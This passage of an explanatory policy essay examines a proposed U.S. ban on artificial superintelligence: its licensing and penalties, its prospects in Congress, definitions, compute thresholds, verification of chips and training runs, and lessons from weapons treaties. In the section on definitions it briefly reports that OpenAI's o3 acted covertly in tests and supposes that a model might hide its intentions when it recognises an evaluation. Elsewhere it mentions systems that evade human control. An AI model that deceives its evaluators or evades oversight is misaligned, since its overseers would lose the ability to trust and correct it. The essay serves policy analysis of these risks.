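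The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued safety rules, which could take a long time. The Department of Homeland Security opened within a few months of its founding law in 2002, but it absorbed 22 existing agencies, while the AI department would have to recruit specialists whom AI companies pay extremely well. A president could also prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or shorten it by quickly filling them with people who wanted weak rules.

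After the pause, companies would have to send the department their plans before developing an advanced system and get its approval before deploying it. The department could order a dangerous system disconnected from the internet, altered or disabled. This part of the bill is ordinary licensing, much like the medicines-style system that Max Tegmark wants. Dean Ball's objections to Tegmark's system also apply here.

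The penalties are much heavier than those in the state laws. An individual who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could face a ten-year ban from the industry. Companies could forfeit assets and intellectual property and lose their authorisation to operate. In their early September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar call this last penalty the "corporate death penalty" and compare the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

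This makes *s* enormous in Becker's inequality. If a company worth $1 trillion stood to lose everything, a one-in-200 chance of punishment would offset a $5 billion gain from breaking the law. But some executives have a much larger prize in mind, and a company that expected superintelligence to bring it tens of trillions of dollars might accept much worse odds. The threat of prison probably matters more to these executives. The government might also hesitate to dissolve a company whose models its armed forces used.

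### Prospects in Congress and proposals elsewhere

Both versions of the bill went to committee. An Associated Press report in the *Los Angeles Times* said the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress that had failed to agree on much milder rules (Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026)). Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed it because he thought superintelligence could go extremely well or extremely badly. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, praised the sponsors but told Roll Call that he wanted "a more measured approach".

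Bills that have not passed lapse when the new Congress begins in January 2027. Sanders said in a December speech that he would revive his bill then, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat who helped introduce the House bill, wants the pause and the ban at the top of her party's agenda from the first day.

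Democratic control would make hearings and a committee vote more likely, but it would not make the bill law. President Trump told the United Nations in September that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in". Overriding his veto would take two-thirds of both chambers, including many Republicans. Unless he changes his mind, a ban has very little chance before his term ends in January 2029.

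Public hostility to data centres might help the campaign a little. Landes counts roughly 45 local ballot measures on data centres in November, including about 33 restrictive ones that passed. But voters there mostly worried about electricity bills and noise, so the results are weak evidence of their views on superintelligence. In March, Sanders had tried to use AI's dependence on data centres by introducing a bill in the U.S. Senate (2026) to stop construction of new ones until Congress passed AI safeguards.

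British campaigners also have a bill. In *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, Perrigo (2026) links the two countries' proposals to fears that powerful systems will escape human control. The British sponsor, quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, argued for the bill on grounds of sovereignty, calling a superintelligence "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". ControlAI, a campaign group, says it is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans.

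A British ban could affect Google DeepMind, which is based in London, but it could not stop an American or Chinese company from building the same system at home. Its main value would be diplomatic, because it would show that one government was willing to bind itself first. The bill would probably need the British government's support to pass, since the government largely controls Parliament's timetable.

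On 4 December 2026 Tegmark's Future of Life Institute published a draft law of its own, the *AI Threat Prevention Act*, by Hamza Chaudhry. It would require independent safety testing before anyone used or deployed AI systems that could enable cyberattacks, help build chemical or biological weapons, or evade human control, and it would ban the most dangerous systems. If "used" includes a developer's own use, the testing would come early enough to help prevent a loss of control. No member of Congress has introduced the draft yet.

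Both American proposals would cover biological misuse and loss of control in one statute, so their supporters evidently see no need for separate laws. They disagree more sharply over what the government should do before it can tell which systems are dangerous. Sanders and Casar would stop all advanced development in the meantime, while the institute emphasises tests.

### How to define what is forbidden

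The sponsors changed their definition of superintelligence within about three weeks. Their early summary covered systems whose abilities "match or exceed" human ones across "a broad range of domains or tasks", and systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level. Frontier models already match professionals at a broad range of written tasks, so this version might have banned products on sale. By 23 September, the definition required a system to exceed human performance "across most domains", according to the press release in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

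That wording is better, but it does not specify which humans the system has to outperform. A model that outperforms the average adult in most academic subjects could arguably qualify today. If the comparison is with the best specialist in each field, the ban might not apply until much later. Someone would also have to decide what counts as a domain, since a list with many kinds of physical work would give a very different answer from a list of university subjects.

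Trump complicated the terminology on 29 September by ordering federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in official documents. He also asked his science adviser to propose a legal definition. According to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*, the order for now defines the new term to include everything in the existing statutory definition of AI, which covers ordinary systems that make predictions or recommendations. Congress could end up with one law that applies "super intelligence" to a film recommender and another that bans "superintelligence" because it might overthrow the government, though careful drafting could easily fix this.

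The other half of the bill's definition, the ability to destroy or disempower humanity, is harder to apply. It describes what people fear, but nobody can safely test for it, and the clearest proof, an attempt, would come too late. Experts could estimate it from a system's skill at hacking, persuasion and planning, but they would disagree.

Regulators can apply a compute threshold before training starts, because the developer knows roughly how many operations a planned run will use. But the threshold selects systems by size, so it would treat a large translation model like a large general-purpose agent. It could also miss a dangerous system assembled from several smaller models or improved after training with little extra compute.

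In November, David Sacks, who used to advise Trump on AI, criticised the same 10²⁵ cutoff in a different safety proposal. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he said it was about one-hundredth of the 10²⁷ operations of leading models, and that it could help the richest laboratories by burdening small developers. An earlier bill, U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), used 10²⁶. The 10²⁵ cutoff does look low for regulating only today's leaders, but someone who wants to stop a superintelligence with certainty would want the gap as a safety margin.

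The bill's precursor characteristics are meant to fall between these two, since officials can test for them while a system is still fairly weak. But they are too broad. Anthropic already treats several of its models as capable of significantly helping someone make a known weapon, and OpenAI's o3 acted covertly in some of its tests. If having ever misled anyone counts as a capacity to deceive, every chatbot has that capacity. The department could require a more serious kind of deception, but it would then need to measure a model's intentions, and a model that recognised the test might hide them.

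A ban avoids less of the testing problem than its supporters hope. Regulators would not have to determine whether a superintelligence is safe, but they would have to determine whether a system is a superintelligence or is about to become one. Only the compute rule works without examining the model's behaviour.

### How quickly a compute threshold goes out of date

Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation. If the compute required falls by a factor of *r* every year, the time in years until it has fallen tenfold is

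*t* = ln 10 ÷ ln *r*

If the yearly fall is threefold, *t* is 2.303 ÷ 1.099, or about 2.1 years. If it is sixfold, *t* is 2.303 ÷ 1.792, or about 1.3 years.

The threefold rate is close to the central estimate of Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024). They compared language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction each year. Their 95% confidence interval for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to annual reductions of 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold. The sixfold rate is slightly above that range.

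| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for a tenfold fall | Time for a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 3.9 years | 7.8 years |
| Threefold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| Sixfold | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |

These rates are rough. The researchers measured how well models predict text, which differs from skill at virology or at evading control. Their data also end before developers began training models to reason at length, so the rate for recent models may well be faster. A ban could slow that rate, because nobody could legally run the largest experiments.

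The last column applies to the bill. By Sacks's figures, the leading models of 2026 used about 100 times the threshold. If the threshold stayed fixed, a developer could match their abilities without crossing it after about 4.2 years at the threefold rate, or 2.6 years at the sixfold rate. If the first superintelligence would need 10²⁸ operations today, the number needed would fall below the threshold in about 6.3 years at the threefold rate, or 3.9 years at the sixfold rate.

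The sponsors anticipated this, and the bill has the new department's secretary adjust the threshold every year. To hold permitted capability constant at the threefold rate, the secretary would have to lower the limit to about 4 × 10²³ operations after three years. That is close to what OpenAI used in 2020 to train GPT-3, which was impressive then but which nobody thought could take over the world. At the sixfold rate, the limit would have to fall to that level in about two years.

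The initial threshold of 10²⁵ is so far below the frontier that the secretary could wait before lowering it. Eventually the rule would cover university laboratories and small companies, which would complain to Congress. The secretary would face lobbying every year and have no agreed measure of danger, and so might easily leave the threshold unchanged or raise it.

### What an international ban would have to verify

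A superintelligence built in another country would defeat the purpose of an American ban, so the bill would make it official policy to seek a worldwide ban through treaties, cooperation with allies and export controls. Other governments would want proof that the United States was complying, and Americans would want the same from China. That proof would have to cover chips, the data centers that house them and the computations they run.

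Inspectors could register each advanced chip when it left the factory and check later that it was where the owner claimed. Few companies make such chips, so the count could start out accurate. But small losses would matter. An Nvidia H100, a widely used chip from 2022, performs very roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. For a run of 10²⁵ operations, 1,000 of them would need

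10²⁵ ÷ (1,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds

or about 290 days. Now suppose, to invent a figure, that factories made five million such chips a year and inspectors lost track of 1%. The missing 50,000 could finish that run in about six days. A run of 10²⁷ operations would take them about 19 months, which gives spies and whistleblowers much longer to notice. A low threshold leaves a wider safety margin but is considerably harder to police.

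A data centre for 50,000 such chips would draw about 70 megawatts, as much as a town. Satellites can photograph its construction, cooling equipment and power lines. A government could disguise the data centre as part of a large factory, but would have to keep the builders, engineers and electricity company quiet.

The hardest thing to check is whether the chips in a declared data centre are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that each chip occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was working on. The developer would give inspectors a record of its training runs. The inspectors would then choose some chips at random, read their snapshots and repeat small parts of the training to check whether the record was accurate.

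Random sampling makes this cheaper than it sounds. If a cheating developer used 1% of its chips for a secret run, and inspectors examined 300 chips chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one of the guilty ones would be

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

or about 95%. The calculation assumes that nobody tampered with the snapshots, which would require more secure hardware than most existing data centres have. It also assumes that governments would let foreign inspectors near computers that do military or commercially secret work. That is a political problem, and the arms-control treaties of the Cold War suggest that it takes years to solve.

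*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is a draft treaty that would limit training compute worldwide. In addition to technical checks, it would protect whistleblowers who report illegal or dangerous AI development and set up an emergency hotline. Members would share the benefits of safe AI, to give countries a reason to join.

### Talks between the United States and China

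Nothing on this scale is under negotiation. After Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in late September 2026, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The governments planned another exchange by November. They could use such a channel to warn each other that an AI system had escaped, which would be valuable, but neither could use it to check what the other is building.

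Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wanted the summit to produce an agreement on basic inspections and safety standards. The administration takes nearly the opposite position. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council on 23 September that governments should avoid new international bodies that might constrain innovation, a description that would cover an inspectorate for superintelligence.

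Some AI executives have asked for something milder than a ban. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to accepting outside evaluators without waiting for others. According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match that commitment, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". By the end of November Amodei was also calling for federal legislation on AI safety.

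Slowing AI development would give safety researchers more time, and it does not require a definition of superintelligence. But it would need an agreed measure of pace, and each company would have to believe that the others were keeping to the agreed pace. An agreement among companies to delay products might also break competition law, so they would probably need the government's permission. According to TechRadar, the larger difference is that OpenAI has described raising limits on AI as safety methods improve, while Sanders wants superintelligence to remain illegal permanently.

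### Three treaties against dangerous weapons

Governments have tried to prohibit dangerous technologies before, and how they fared depended a good deal on whether anyone could check.

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Its members may not develop, produce or stockpile biological agents in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. The treaty created no inspectorate. A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto.

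The Soviet Union helped create the treaty and then violated it. Within two years of signing, it set up Biopreparat, which did civilian research as a cover for a weapons programme that came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the truth but had no right to inspect, and they learned the programme's size only when Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

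This record is evidence against the claim that biological weapons are easier to regulate than superintelligence. The ban on state weapons programs failed to stop the Soviet Union for nearly two decades because a weapons laboratory looks like a vaccine laboratory, and negotiators have never managed to add inspections. Inspectors would be more likely to find a secret AI project of comparable size. But if a violation produced a superintelligence, the world might not survive it as it survived the Soviet one.

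The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is much stronger. It bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons, and an international organisation in The Hague inspects military sites and commercial chemical plants. By July 2023 its members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, more than 70,000 tonnes. A member can also demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, but none did so in the treaty's first 25 years.

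Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but inspectors kept finding traces of substances it had not declared. Its government later used chlorine and sarin against its own people, which investigators established afterwards from samples, witnesses and the remains of munitions. Russia then vetoed an extension of the joint investigation at the Security Council. The treaty worked well for countries that were willing to disarm, but against a determined cheat it mainly provided proof after the attack, which would be of little use against a superintelligence.

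This convention offers a good answer to the definition problem. It forbids any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, and it separately lists particular chemicals for routine inspection. The Novichok nerve agents, which attackers used in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, were not on the list but were still illegal as weapons. Members added them to the list the following year. A superintelligence treaty could likewise ban the outcome in general terms and use a compute threshold only to decide where inspectors should look. An out-of-date threshold would weaken the inspections, but it would not make the dangerous system legal.

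The earlier prohibition that campaigners mention most is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970. It lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbids the other members to acquire them. In return, the five promise to negotiate towards disarmament, and all members may have peaceful nuclear technology. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency account for nuclear material at declared sites. In 1963 President Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The treaty is part of the reason, along with American security guarantees and the high cost of the weapons.

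The treaty's failures came to light in several ways. In 1992, inspectors used chemical analysis to show that North Korea's account of its plutonium could not be right, but North Korea still announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Iraq hid a large nuclear weapons programme from inspectors until it lost the 1991 Gulf War. An exiled opposition group exposed Iran's secret enrichment site in 2002.

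| Treaty | How members check compliance | A major breach | How others found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | No inspectorate | Soviet Union, 1970s to early 1990s | Defector, then admission |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Inspections of military and industrial sites | Syria, after 2013 | Samples and witnesses after attacks |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Accounting for nuclear material, inspections | North Korea, by 1992 | Analysis of plutonium samples |

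Nuclear controls are a useful model for enforcing a ban on superintelligence, because AI chips, like fissile material, are scarce, physical and countable. They are a much weaker guide to the politics. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let the leading powers keep their bombs, while a ban on superintelligence would have to restrain the United States and China, which are furthest ahead. However, nobody would have to give up a weapon they already owned. Another difference is that enriching uranium has become easier only gradually, while the cost of AI has been falling threefold every year.

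All three treaties had some cheats, but each was still well worth having because fewer weapons programmes meant less danger. A superintelligence treaty with one cheat might also be worth having, depending on how long it delayed that cheat and what researchers learned in the meantime.

### Why Aum Shinrikyo is a different problem

These treaties restrain governments, and private groups are not parties to them. Japan joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1982, but Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that wanted to bring about an apocalypse, still spent the early 1990s trying to make weapons from botulinum toxin and anthrax. It failed for practical reasons. Its members sprayed anthrax from a Tokyo building in 1993, but they had grown a strain that vets use in vaccines, and nobody is known to have fallen ill.

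Aum then had more success with chemical weapons. It bought materials through companies it controlled, made sarin, and released it in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. The Chemical Weapons Convention was not yet in force, but even a perfect treaty among states would have depended on the Japanese police to enforce it. The police had reasons to suspect the cult well before the subway attack, but were slow to move against a registered religious organisation.

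Domestic controls, such as checks on suppliers and ordinary detective work, matter most against a small group. Treaties help indirectly by requiring every member to put such controls into law, so that a group cannot just buy its supplies in a neighboring country.

Biological misuse is already within reach of small groups, or close to it, which is why DNA screening gets so much attention. Only large companies and governments currently have the resources to try to build superintelligence. Aum was rich, but it could hardly have bought tens of thousands of scarce chips and hired leading AI researchers without anyone noticing. States have a fairly good record of restraining a few large, visible organisations when they agree to do it.

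That advantage is temporary. At the threefold rate, the compute needed for a given system falls ten-thousandfold in about eight and a half years, and at the sixfold rate in a little over five. By then, a wealthy cult could be capable of a project that now requires a national effort, and states would have to back a treaty with something like the policing of small laboratories.

### Rivals, enforcement and lost benefits

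The most common objection to a ban is that rivals will not comply. Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and Casar says that some people in the tech industry oppose a compulsory domestic pause without an international agreement.

Whether a country should hold back depends partly on how dangerous its leaders think superintelligence is. Suppose they give a value of +1 to building one first and controlling it, −1 to a rival doing so, −10 to a disaster that kills everyone, and 0 to nobody building one. They think that a country working alone has a 10% chance of causing the disaster. If both countries race, haste raises the risk to 15%, and otherwise each is equally likely to win. The first country's expected results are:

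| | The rival stops | The rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| This country stops | 0 | −1.9 |
| This country builds | −0.1 | −1.5 |

If the rival builds, this country does slightly better by racing (−1.5) than by stopping (−1.9). But if the rival stops, this country does better by stopping too, because a 10% chance of disaster outweighs the prize. Neither side wants to cheat if the other stops, so the treaty mainly has to reassure each that the other has really stopped, which inspections can do.

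If the leaders think the risk of building alone is only 5%, the value of doing so while the rival stops becomes 0.95 − 0.5, or +0.45. With these values, cheating becomes attractive once they put the risk below about 9%, and a treaty would then need penalties severe enough to deter it. The numbers are invented, but evidence that persuaded both governments of the danger would do more for a treaty than almost any detail of its drafting. Sceptics who think the risk is tiny are consistent when they predict that countries will cheat.

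Enforcement could also lead to war. Eliezer Yudkowsky accepts that governments might have to bomb an illegal data centre, and governments have already attacked nuclear sites. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the 1981 raid led Saddam Hussein to start a determined secret weapons programme. Such attacks can destroy facilities, but they also lead the target to hide later ones more carefully.

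Supporters of a ban reply that war is a last resort, and that chip controls and trade sanctions would come first. That is reasonable for most countries, but threatening a nuclear power with an airstrike is either a bluff or a serious risk of nuclear war. A treaty that the United States and China both wanted would avoid most of this problem, because together they could put great pressure on other countries.

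Narayanan and Kapoor's worry that enforcement would need more and more surveillance applies less at the start of a ban. Chemical weapons inspectors have made thousands of visits to industrial sites without any country becoming a police state, and an inspector of large data centres would deal with a few hundred companies. But anyone who supports a ban should probably say in advance how low a compute threshold they would still support as the threshold falls.

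A ban would also delay whatever good a superintelligence might do. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in his 2025 essay *Personal Superintelligence* for making it available to everyone. Casar answers that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he is excited about "medical breakthroughs", which less capable AI could still help achieve. But a superintelligence might cure diseases that weaker systems could not, and people with those diseases would die during the delay.

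That cost can be compared with the risk. About 60 million people die every year. Suppose that a safe superintelligence would prevent a tenth of those deaths, so that a ten-year delay costs 60 million lives. The world has about 8.2 billion people. Counting only those alive now, the delay would save more lives than it cost if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than

60 million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.7%

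or 0.7 percentage points. If superintelligence would prevent half of all deaths, the delay would have to reduce the risk by about 3.7 points. Someone who thinks extinction is a real possibility should find either figure modest, while someone who shares Ball's estimate of 0.01% for a deadly AI takeover should reject the delay in both cases.

The calculation assumes that the delay makes the eventual system safer. If nobody worked out how to control a superintelligence during a ten-year delay, the delay would cause just as many deaths without reducing the risk. The calculation also supports a ban that can end. Sanders and Casar propose a permanent ban, although a later Congress could repeal it, whereas the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement set conditions for lifting its prohibition.
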